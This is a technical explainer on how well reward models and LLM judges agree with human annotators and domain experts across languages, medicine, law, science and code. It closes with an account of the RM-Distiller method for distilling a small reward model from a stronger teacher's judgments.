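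The strongest generalist on CheemsBench, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier, scored only about 75% on it, compared with 93.8% on RewardBench. To test whether different training data would help, Wen and colleagues trained classifiers from one base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on a range of datasets. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the two halves of CheemsBench.

| Training data | Public prompts | Users' instructions |
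|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (English) | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (English) | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| HH-RLHF-cn (its Chinese counterpart) | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Huozi (Chinese) | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| New Chinese data, GPT-4o labels | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| New Chinese data, human labels | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| New Chinese data, both, after filtering | 85.7% | 83.2% |

The last two rows show that a classifier can learn to predict these annotators' choices more than 80% of the time. Noisy labels therefore don't limit accuracy to 75%, and the generalists fail to capture something learnable about those choices.

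The source of the labels appears to matter more than the language or the amount of data. The best English datasets produced better classifiers than the older Chinese ones, and HH-RLHF worked better in English than in Chinese. Hong and colleagues also found little benefit in translating English pairs before training. With new Chinese prompts and answers, 332,370 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o gave about the same accuracy as UltraFeedback, while 37,618 labelled by humans gave an improvement of about 8 points.

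The human-labelled training data and the test data came from the same annotation procedure, and largely the same models wrote the answers in both. Some of the 8 points may therefore reflect the habits of these annotators rather than the preferences of Chinese speakers in general. Labels from a second, separately recruited group of annotators could show how many.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether CheemsBench predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 26 reward models each pick the best of 32 answers, and compared the quality of the picks with the models' benchmark scores. CheemsBench predicted the results better than RewardBench did, on Chinese tasks and on an English one. The better prediction in English probably comes from using realistic answers of similar quality, ranked by people, since Chinese content cannot explain it. A native test therefore exposes failings that translated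 tests miss, but some of those failings would also show up in English if the English test were equally hard.

### How often researchers check judges against people

Natively written tests exist for few languages, but a team working in another language can still ask speakers to score a sample of answers and compare their scores with the judge's. Of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one of the languages they used. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no check.

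The figure of 23 is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper counts even if it checked its judge in only one language. One of these papers built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers with no check used judges in low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to score Nepali text, and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, as the correct answers.

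The few direct comparisons between judges and people in African languages do not support a simple rule for correcting a judge. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They agreed with annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often and less predictably in Igbo. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 and native speakers scored language lessons in ten African languages. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the judge, so a team that assumed judges were too lenient in low-resource languages would have corrected the scores in the wrong direction.

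### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases in which two raters agree can be high even if neither has paid attention to the answers. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for this. In essence they compute:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to answer questions that called for financial and other regulated advice, or for automated decisions about people. They translated the answers into Arabic with Google Translate and had six LLM judges assess whether each one was safe. On average, two judges agreed on 79% of the Arabic answers, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01.

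The observed 79% agreement is no better than chance, because "safe" was by far the most common label. If two judges each labelled 88% of answers "safe" at random, both would say "safe" for about 77.4% of the answers and "unsafe" for about 1.4%, so they would agree on about 79% without reading any of them.

When most judges call nearly everything safe, one with a stricter standard is enough to bring alpha down to about zero, so the low alpha does not mean that the six judges were guessing. In English, the stricter judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Alpha for the English originals was −0.04, so Arabic does not explain the low alpha either. On questions about violence and other overt harms, where the labels were more varied, the judges agreed on 91% of the Arabic answers and alpha was 0.60.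 All these figures measure agreement between judges, so even a high alpha would not have shown that an Arabic speaker agreed with them.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares the scores that a human annotator and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge, gave to 1,238 answers on four criteria. On two criteria, they gave the same score about 60% of the time, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was about 0.1. The annotator gave almost every answer zero on these criteria, averaging 0.05, while Gemini averaged 0.57 and 0.51. On another criterion, they gave the same score 91% of the time and kappa was 0.83.

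The remaining criterion has the same problem with score levels. The judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the annotator, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but gave the same score only 22% of the time. Its average score was 1.56, while the annotator's was 0.77. A team could use this judge to choose between two Igbo answers on that criterion, but not to decide whether an answer was good enough to publish. Because there was only one annotator, the comparison also cannot show how closely two Igbo speakers would have agreed.

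### Judging stories about African communities

A judge can also fail in a language it reads well. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had language models write illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities. The stories were in English, or in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Nineteen people from the communities scored how well each story fitted their culture, from 0 to 100, and five judges scored the stories using the same instructions.

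For the Luo of western Kenya, the judges' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A modest correlation is hard to confirm with about 40 stories per community, so the judges may have had a slight ability to match AmaXhosa scores. AmaXhosa participants agreed with each other about as well as Luo participants did, so the human scores were not the main problem.

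The Xichangana results show why agreement among judges cannot replace human ratings. The human scores averaged 24.5, but all five judges scored the stories 35 to 45 points higher, an error that comparing the judges only with each other would have missed. The correlations for this community are less informative than the difference in score level, because the participants' scores fell in a narrow range and they agreed poorly on which stories were better. Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 erred in the other direction on stories about the Kikuyu of central Kenya, scoring them 14 to 16 points lower than the community did.

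Participants often complained about things that only someone from the community would notice. Xichangana readers objected to a man wearing a hat in a hospital, which they consider disrespectful, and to grammar typical of Brazil. AmaXhosa readers found a traditional dance described as a food. Translating such a story into English would not help a judge that lacks this knowledge, since most of the stories were already in English.

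### Why M-GATE found no drop in low-resource languages

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the average score from three judges with the average from three professional linguists on 300 items. The correlation was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges gave scores 0.21 lower than the linguists on average, but there was no average difference in the low-resource group.

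The task explains most of the contrast. A model translated an English sentence into Tigrinya, for example, and then back into English. The judges compared the two English versions without seeing the Tigrinya, as did the linguists, who were native English speakers. The result shows that judges can recognise lost meaning in English whichever language the text has passed through, but not whether they can judge an answer written in Tigrinya.

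The judges also had an easier task. For all but the simplest sentences, their instructions stated exactly which meaning had to be preserved, and sometimes included examples that deserved a 5, a 3 and a 1. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, participants relied on their own sense of what fits their community, and the judges had no examples from that community. Averaging the scores of three judges and three linguists also helped by cancelling out some of their individual quirks. The correlation between a single judge and a single linguist was about 0.65.

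Comparing the original English with a back-translation is a useful way to check whether a translation kept its meaning without assessing the Tigrinya itself. The comparison does not show whether the Tigrinya was grammatical or polite, and it can miss errors because a model that makes a mistake in one direction may undo it in the other. Burkert and colleagues did not use judges to assess grammar explanations in the target languages because earlier research had found judges inconsistent in those languages.

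Their own grammar test supports that caution. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, half of them with an error, and models classified each sentence as correct or incorrect. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most scored near zero. The test exaggerates how often a judge will encounter errors it can't detect, because the linguists had picked sentences that other models misjudged. On ordinary sentences, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. When models were wrong, they more often accepted a faulty sentence than rejected a good one.

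M-GATE's sampling method would improve almost any check of a judge. Most translations in normal use score near the top of the scale, so a random sample would have contained few bad ones. Burkert and colleagues instead took equal numbers from four bands of scores. A team checking safety labels in Arabic could similarly include a good share of examples that Arabic speakers had labelled unsafe. A judge that labelled everything safe would then no longer appear to agree with those speakers.

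## How general judges fare in medicine, law, science and code

A general judge can go wrong in an expert field because it lacks a fact, such as a drug's maximum dose, or because it misses an error that a specialist would notice. Even with the necessary knowledge, it can apply the standards of general chat, such as fluency and thoroughness, instead of the standards experts use.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Chinese administrative law. The question is what an agency should do if a company it has fined 70,000 yuan fails to pay. One answer has three numbered steps: demand payment in writing, add a daily surcharge capped at an unstated proportion of the fine, and apply to a court. The chosen answer is a dense paragraph that covers the same steps but gives the surcharge as 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the fine.

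A reader can work out from the paragraph that the company will owe another 2,100 yuan a day until the surcharge reaches 70,000 yuan, after about 33 days. A judge with general standards could easily prefer the numbered steps, which are easier to follow and give more detail about the written demand. To choose correctly, the judge would have to know the rate, or at least know that a lawyer would expect the answer to state one.

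### How closely experts agree with each other

Experts, like ordinary annotators, disagree about answers, so no judge can match all of them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains health conversations, answers from language models, and criteria that a good answer should meet. Physicians decided whether each answer met a criterion, and OpenAI compared their decisions with those of GPT-4.1, the model it used as a grader. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians. Two to five physicians had assessed each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

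OpenAI reports the grader's agreement as a macro F1 of 0.709. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 combines precision (how often a physician agrees when the grader uses the label) with recall (how often the grader agrees when a physician uses it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their decisions. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of about 0.44.

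Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A team writing its own test questions could therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by including the patient's details, but the improvement would probably be small because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

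*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for law and finance. Lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. On 101 of the tasks, the researchers compared three model judges with two experts. GPT-4.1 and o4 Mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse.

In both studies the judge had written criteria. For example, one PRBench criterion takes points off an answer that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. A judge can apply this criterion by looking for the section number, without knowing why the section is irrelevant. These results show that a judge can apply experts' standards once someone has written them down, but they are weak evidence that it would apply the same standards without written criteria.

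Agreement also depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 when judges check clinical documents or extracted facts, but 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where physicians also agree less with each other. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts scored each of 50 mediation cases. They agreed poorly on how satisfied the parties were (kappa 0.34) and much better on the risk of litigation (0.61), and the LLM judges followed the same pattern.

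Many comparisons of model judges with legal experts are too small to support firm conclusions. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and the model judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several model judges with one expert on 30 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, and warns that the agreement scores are unreliable.

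The choice of reference can matter more than sample size. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the median agreement between judges and experts was 0.83. But one judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority in only 51%. The first measure is more lenient because either verdict counts as correct when the experts split.

Two more studies allow a direct comparison between judges and experts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, also tested graders on a small part of the English original. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts chose between AI-written research reports. The table shows both studies' results alongside the earlier ones.

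| Task | Experts | Items | Measure | Judge and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 29,511 cases | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| HealthBench, small sample | HealthBench physicians | 52 cases | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Law and finance answers | Two per task | 101 tasks | Kappa | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59 |
| Satisfaction with mediation | Three legal experts | 50 cases | Kappa | 0.23–0.36 | 0.34 |
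| Research reports | Five per pair | 10 pairs | Agreement | 68% | 58% |

In the last row, the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. That is less strange than it looks. Suppose that one report in each pair is better, and that each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing it. Two experts agree if both choose it or both miss it:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

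A judge that always chose the better report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. The study's figures fit this well, but the 68% is based on 50 human judgments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If two physicians agree on 75% of cases, and their disagreements are random errors, a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on about 85%. A judge that agrees with each physician on only 75% of cases may still be making many mistakes of its own. If the physicians have real differences of opinion, however, there may be no right answer for the judge to find.

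### What clinicians and researchers reward

A reward model trained on experts' choices will learn any preference they have for polished answers. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated the answers on several criteria, from −2 to +2, so the researchers could check whether each clinician preferred the answer they considered safer.

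In about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians rated their preferred answer as less accurate than the other 2.1% of the time and as more harmful 4.0% of the time. Ties were much more common, at 37% for accuracy and 42% for harmlessness. These figures show that clinicians seldom chose an answer they considered more harmful, and that they had to choose on other grounds when two answers seemed equally safe. This is a weaker claim than Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

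The researchers then tested which ratings best predicted the choice, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and approaches 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. All five scored 0.73, so the two groups overlap considerably. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features, which is questionable for completeness, since a medical answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

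The mismatch looks worse when whole models are compared. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B to every other model, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. The models did not all answer the same questions, so part of this difference may come from harder cases. Even so, a team paying clinicians for a small dataset would do well to collect separate accuracy and harm ratings with each preference, since a preference alone doesn't show whether an answer won for being safer or for being clearer.

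Researchers comparing scientific answers seem less swayed by length than some judges are. *SciArena* (2025) is a platform on which researchers vote on pairs of answers that cite the scientific literature. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave four judges 12,249 of these pairs, which 102 researchers had voted on. They then estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, holding the other features constant.

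Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B strongly favoured longer answers, while length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Length also had little effect on the choices of Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a judge. But Skywork penalised citations far more than the researchers did. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 12.8 points less likely to win with Skywork and 3.5 points less likely with the researchers. Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the cited papers, so they could judge the citations by little more than their appearance.

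Asking a judge to ignore length did not help much. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, each of the four judges gave the same verdict as before on at least 97% of pairs.

Some scientific judgments depend on knowing the existing work in a field. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from 105 researchers who had written AI papers and who compared literature reviews on topics they knew. General judges' rankings of the systems that wrote the reviews had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the researchers' rankings. The judges did worst at assessing how a review organised its field and what research it suggested. The main ranking has only ten entries, so the exact correlation is uncertain. However, calibrating a judge on the experts' preferences raised the correlation to about 0.78, roughly the consistency between experts, so the original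 judges had missed something that the experts shared.

### Legal judgments with and without a reference answer

Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark helps distinguish judges that lack legal knowledge from those that apply the wrong criteria. Its 1,331 preference pairs cover 41 tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments, with answers from about 30 models. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers against them. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking the resulting pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic score.

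In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge, reached 86.9% on the full benchmark. It could exceed the human figure partly because the researchers had already removed pairs on which the student and the automatic score disagreed.

The researchers also gave some judges a reference answer to each question. In a separate test, they asked the judges to write their own criteria before choosing.

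| Judge | Question and answers only | With a reference answer | With its own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 75.9% |

Qwen3-14B with a reference answer scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 without one. This suggests that much of the smaller model's weakness comes from missing information, and that a team with a limited budget might do better to pay lawyers for reference answers than to pay for a larger judge.

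However, part of the gain comes from giving the judge information it could not have worked out. In one pair, the answers predict prison sentences of 18 and 30 months for a man who practised medicine without a licence. The court gave him 16. Legal knowledge alone does not lead to exactly 16, but a judge that has seen the number only has to check which answer is closer. Such prediction tasks make up nearly half of the benchmark's "decision" category, where a reference raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78.9% to 93.9%. Having a reference lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 in legal writing, where one reference cannot cover every good draft.

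Criteria that the judges wrote themselves made little difference to four of them but lowered Kimi K2.5's score by almost nine points. Huang and colleagues suggest that models tend to write generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that miss the specific legal issue. In the case of the unpaid fine, a "completeness" criterion would not include a check for the 3% rate.

They also conclude that general chat models make better legal judges than most models trained specifically as reward models. That is true of the overall ranking, but the largest chat models are far bigger than any reward model in the test. When the base model is the same, the newer reward models score higher. The Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for Qwen3-8B itself, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9%, compared with 67.4% for Llama. An older Skywork classifier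 did no better than Llama, but the newer results suggest that general preference training does transfer to law, adding about two to four points.

Training a language model on legal tasks also does not necessarily make it a better judge. LegalOne-8B, a specialised legal model, scored 7 points higher than Qwen3-8B on legal knowledge, but 16 points lower on legal writing and one point lower overall.

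### Code and mathematics

In code and mathematics, a program can often check an answer, so labels need not depend on professional opinion. The judge still has to predict the result of that check by reading the answer. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *RM-OPD* that a judge must verify each step of a mathematical solution and reason about what code does, including in unusual cases.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 40 existing reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. Each pair differs on one of five criteria. The labels come from test results, measured running times, security checks and changes that developers had accepted into public software projects. Language models confirmed the purpose of each change. No panel of programmers compared the pairs, so there is no figure for agreement between experts. The table shows three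 strong general reward models and a specialist model that the same researchers trained on more than 350,000 pairs of programs.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
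| Themis-RM, 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

The general models were worst at judging speed, which a computer can measure exactly, and better at judging readability, which is largely a matter of opinion. Knowing whether an answer can be checked therefore helps a developer decide how to get reliable labels, but not predict how well a general reward model will do. When running the code is practical, developers can measure its speed instead of using a reward model. Paul and colleagues point out that running it is often impractical, because most real code depends on other software and cannot run by itself.

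The specialist's results show that a model of the same size can learn to recognise faster code. Some of its advantage probably comes from familiarity, since the researchers collected part of the training and test data by the same method, though from different projects and dates. A further test suggests that learning to judge correctness teaches a model little about speed. A version trained only on pairs about correctness chose the faster program 58.8% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a version trained only on pairs about speed.

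Changing the programming language affected scores much less than changing the criterion for judging the code. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scored between 77.5% and 84.7% across the eight languages, but between 64.6% and 87.3% across the five criteria. A developer moving a reward model to a new kind of code should first check whether the standard for good code has changed.

The scoring format can also make a capable judge perform poorly. The 14-billion-parameter R3 judge scored 91% on English RewardBench but only 45.4% here. Paul and colleagues had it score each program separately, and they attribute the low result to the coarseness of written scores. If two programs both get 4 out of 5, the judge has not ranked them, which would explain a result below 50%. Putting both programs in the same prompt avoids this problem.

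Even a judge that is highly accurate on correctness can do poorly when programs are altered to mislead it. On a separate set of correct and incorrect programs altered this way, the Skywork classifier's accuracy was about 57%, not far above guessing.

### Whether a good general ranking carries over

JudgeBench, a widely used test with harder pairs than RewardBench, covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can rely less on differences in style.

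*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 existing judges and reward models on RewardBench and JudgeBench. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, did well on the first and poorly on the second. It scored 88.4% on RewardBench, about two points below the best, and 55.8% on JudgeBench, the lowest of the 12. The paper's own example of this pattern is Skywork-Critic-70B, which scored 90.5% and 65.8%. This is a much weaker example. Only one of the other 11 did better on JudgeBench, so Skywork-Critic-70B's score fell mainly because the test is harder.

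Across all 12 judges, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.63. RewardBench can therefore help to rule out weak judges, but it is a poor way to choose among strong ones. Four of the 12 scored between 89.9% and 90.5% on RewardBench and ranged from 63.1% to 67.1% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, which gives each score a sampling error of about two points, so some of these differences are noise.

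A judge's general ability also roughly predicts how well it does in law. The 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models rank in the same order on RewardBench and on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier beats GPT-4o on law, as it did on the seven general benchmarks its developers used. But an overall ranking in law can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best judge of legal knowledge, at 93.0%, yet it scored 73.0% on decision tasks, slightly below Qwen3-4B.

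Code is the most extreme exception. A version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier that scored 93.8% on RewardBench averaged 54.2% on Paul and colleagues' pairs. It scored only 56.7% on correctness, while another classifier built on the same Gemma model scored 84.3%. The gap is so large that a fault in how the model ran may explain it. Either way, a developer who relied on its RewardBench score would have had a nearly useless reward model for code.

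A pairwise test in the right field can also mislead if the reward model will be used for a different task. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average of the existing models on Paul and colleagues' pairs, at 81.2%, followed closely by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier at 80.0%. Paul and colleagues then had each model rank 40 attempts at a programming problem and measured how well it placed fully correct programs in its top ten. Skywork scored 90% to 91%, depending on the programming language, while Athene scored 25% to 29%.

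Huang and colleagues had more success predicting performance in use. Ten reward models and judges each picked the best of four answers that Qwen3-4B had written to questions from two other Chinese legal tests. Their ranking by the quality of the answers they picked had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on the legal benchmark. The best selector raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the lowest-ranked one lowered it to 50.9.

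A team in a field without such a benchmark could label its own test pairs, preferably taken from the answers it will need to rank. With 200 pairs, sampling error is about three points for a judge that is right 80% of the time. A test of that size can distinguish a judge with 87% accuracy from one with 75%, but not two judges a couple of points apart.

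## Distilling a specialised reward model from a stronger model's judgments

A team that can pay specialists to label 200 test pairs may not be able to pay them to label 10,000 training pairs. In distillation, a strong language model (the teacher) labels the training pairs instead, and a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce its judgments. The team could use the teacher as the judge during reinforcement learning, but training requires many scores, and the student, a small classifier, produces them much faster and more cheaply.

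Ordinary distillation needs no human labels. The team collects prompts from the target language or domain and has several language models answer them. The teacher then picks the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student trains on the resulting pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Zhou and colleagues designed RM-Distiller to get more out of each prompt. In their main experiments, they drew 10,000 prompts from a general preference dataset, had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer them, and used GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The student was always a classifier built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

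### Why ordinary distillation fails with little data

The teacher may score two answers 8 and 5, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only their order. Each pair therefore supplies one bit of information, and 1,000 pairs supply about as much as 125 characters of plain text. The student has already learned a lot about language, but this is still very little information for learning how the teacher judges answers.

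Answers from different models are harder to learn from because they differ in many ways at once. Suppose the better answer is correct, 300 words long and has headings, while the worse one is wrong and only a short paragraph. The label fits a preference for correct answers, long answers or answers with headings equally well. A student with few examples will tend to learn whichever rule is easiest to apply, which is rarely the one about correctness.

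*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces habits like these to reward models' training data. The models it tested preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases in the study, their choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

Length is a particularly easy rule to fall back on. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes classifiers trained on HH-RLHF with the labels swapped on half the pairs, which leaves no preference to learn. Their scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for classifiers trained on the original labels.

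The ordinary student that Zhou and colleagues trained with GPT-4o as its teacher has the same problem. They tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The student chose correctly in 91.9% of the "easy" pairs, where the correct answer is more elaborate, but in only 13.6% of the "hard" pairs, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate. It had learned to choose the more elaborate answer almost regardless of content.

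### How RM-Distiller works

In RM-Distiller, the teacher first scores two sampled answers from 1 to 10, as is standard. It also writes its own answer to the prompt as an example of what a good answer contains. It then explains why the rejected answer is worse and edits it just enough to make the two equally good.

In an example from the paper, the prompt asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, which returns the first element. The edited answer is the same sentence with `L[-1]` instead of `L[0]`. The student can't use length or formatting to tell which answer is better, so it has to learn from the content.

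Next, the teacher scores the edited answer. When Zhou and colleagues had it score the two versions from scratch, it often gave them nearly equal scores because they were similar. They therefore give the teacher the rejected answer's score and leave the teacher's explanation of the fault in the conversation. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, this raised the student's average on RewardBench from 75.8% to 78.7%. The drawback is that the teacher scores its own correction just after explaining why one was needed, so it might well give a high score even if the edit introduced a new error.

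A filter then removes edited pairs in which the text did not change or the score did not rise enough. Any change to the text passes, including a complete rewrite. The best results came from requiring the score to rise by more than 3 points. If the scores are whole numbers, an answer that received 7 or more can never produce an edited pair that passes, so the student trains only on corrections of answers that the teacher rated fairly poor. Requiring a minimum rise had a small effect, increasing the student's RewardBench score from 79.2% to 80.2%.

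The remaining edited pairs join the original pairs in the training set. For each pair, the student learns to reproduce the gap between the teacher's two scores:

margin loss = ((student's chosen score − student's rejected score) − (teacher's chosen score − teacher's rejected score))²

Suppose the teacher gave two sampled answers 8 and 5, and the student currently gives them 1.2 and 0.4. The teacher's gap is 3 and the student's is 0.8, so the margin loss is (0.8 − 3)² = 4.84. If the teacher had given them 6 and 5, the margin loss would be only 0.04, because the student's gap would be almost right. The Bradley-Terry loss would be about 0.37 in both cases. The Bradley-Terry loss also keeps pushing the two scores apart however large the gap becomes, while the margin loss narrows a gap that is larger than the teacher's. Neither loss makes scores comparable between prompts or languages.

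During training, RM-Distiller keeps the next-word layer that a classifier normally loses, alongside the new scoring layer, and trains the student to predict the teacher's own answers. The aim is to stop the student from losing its general knowledge of language while it learns to score. For each token (a word or word fragment) in the teacher's answer, the loss is:

token loss = −α × ln(student's probability of the token) + β × divergence

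divergence = sum over the vocabulary of: teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions about the next token. Calculating it requires the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share, so β is zero when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-4o. The average token loss over the whole answer is the generation loss, and the complete objective is:

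total loss = (1 − α − β) × margin loss + generation loss

Zhou and colleagues got their best results with α at 0.2 and, for Qwen3-14B, β also at 0.2, which gives the margin loss a weight of 0.6. Training took about three GPU hours, and the finished reward model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary classifier of the same size.

### Results on general English data

The table shows the student's accuracy as the researchers added each part of the method.

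| Training method | RewardBench, GPT-4o as teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as teacher | RM-Bench, GPT-4o as teacher | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 70.3% | 71.8% | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| With margin loss | 72.7% | 75.7% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| With edited answers as well | 76.8% | 78.7% | 58.8% | 61.5% |
| With generation loss as well | 79.5% | 80.2% | 61.1% | 62.7% |

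The complete method brings the 3-billion-parameter student within four points of its teachers on RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 82.4% as a judge and Qwen3-14B scored 83.9%. The rows rank in the same order in all four columns, which is good evidence that the complete method beats ordinary distillation, though the contribution of each part is less certain.

Adding edited answers also adds up to one training pair for every original pair. Zhou and colleagues did not compare this with adding the same number of ordinary pairs, so some of the gain could come from having more data. The gain from the generation loss depends on its weight, α. With GPT-4o as the teacher, an α of 0.2 raised the RewardBench average from 76.8% to 79.5%, but an α of 0.3 lowered it to 76.0%. The researchers compared these weights on the same benchmark they used to report results, which makes the best weight look slightly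 better than it is.

Training the student to match the gap between the teacher's scores may be no better than the simpler approach of training it to predict each answer's score separately. SteerLM, a comparison method that takes the simpler approach, reached 74.5% with GPT-4o as the teacher and 74.0% with Qwen3-14B. It scored higher than the margin loss with one teacher and lower with the other. Learning the scores themselves is also attractive for developers who want to filter data with a single cut-off.

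The student still relies on style. With GPT-4o as the teacher, RM-Distiller raised the student's accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench from 13.6% to 32.2%, which is still well below chance. On Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with tempting wrong answers, the student scored 51.1%.

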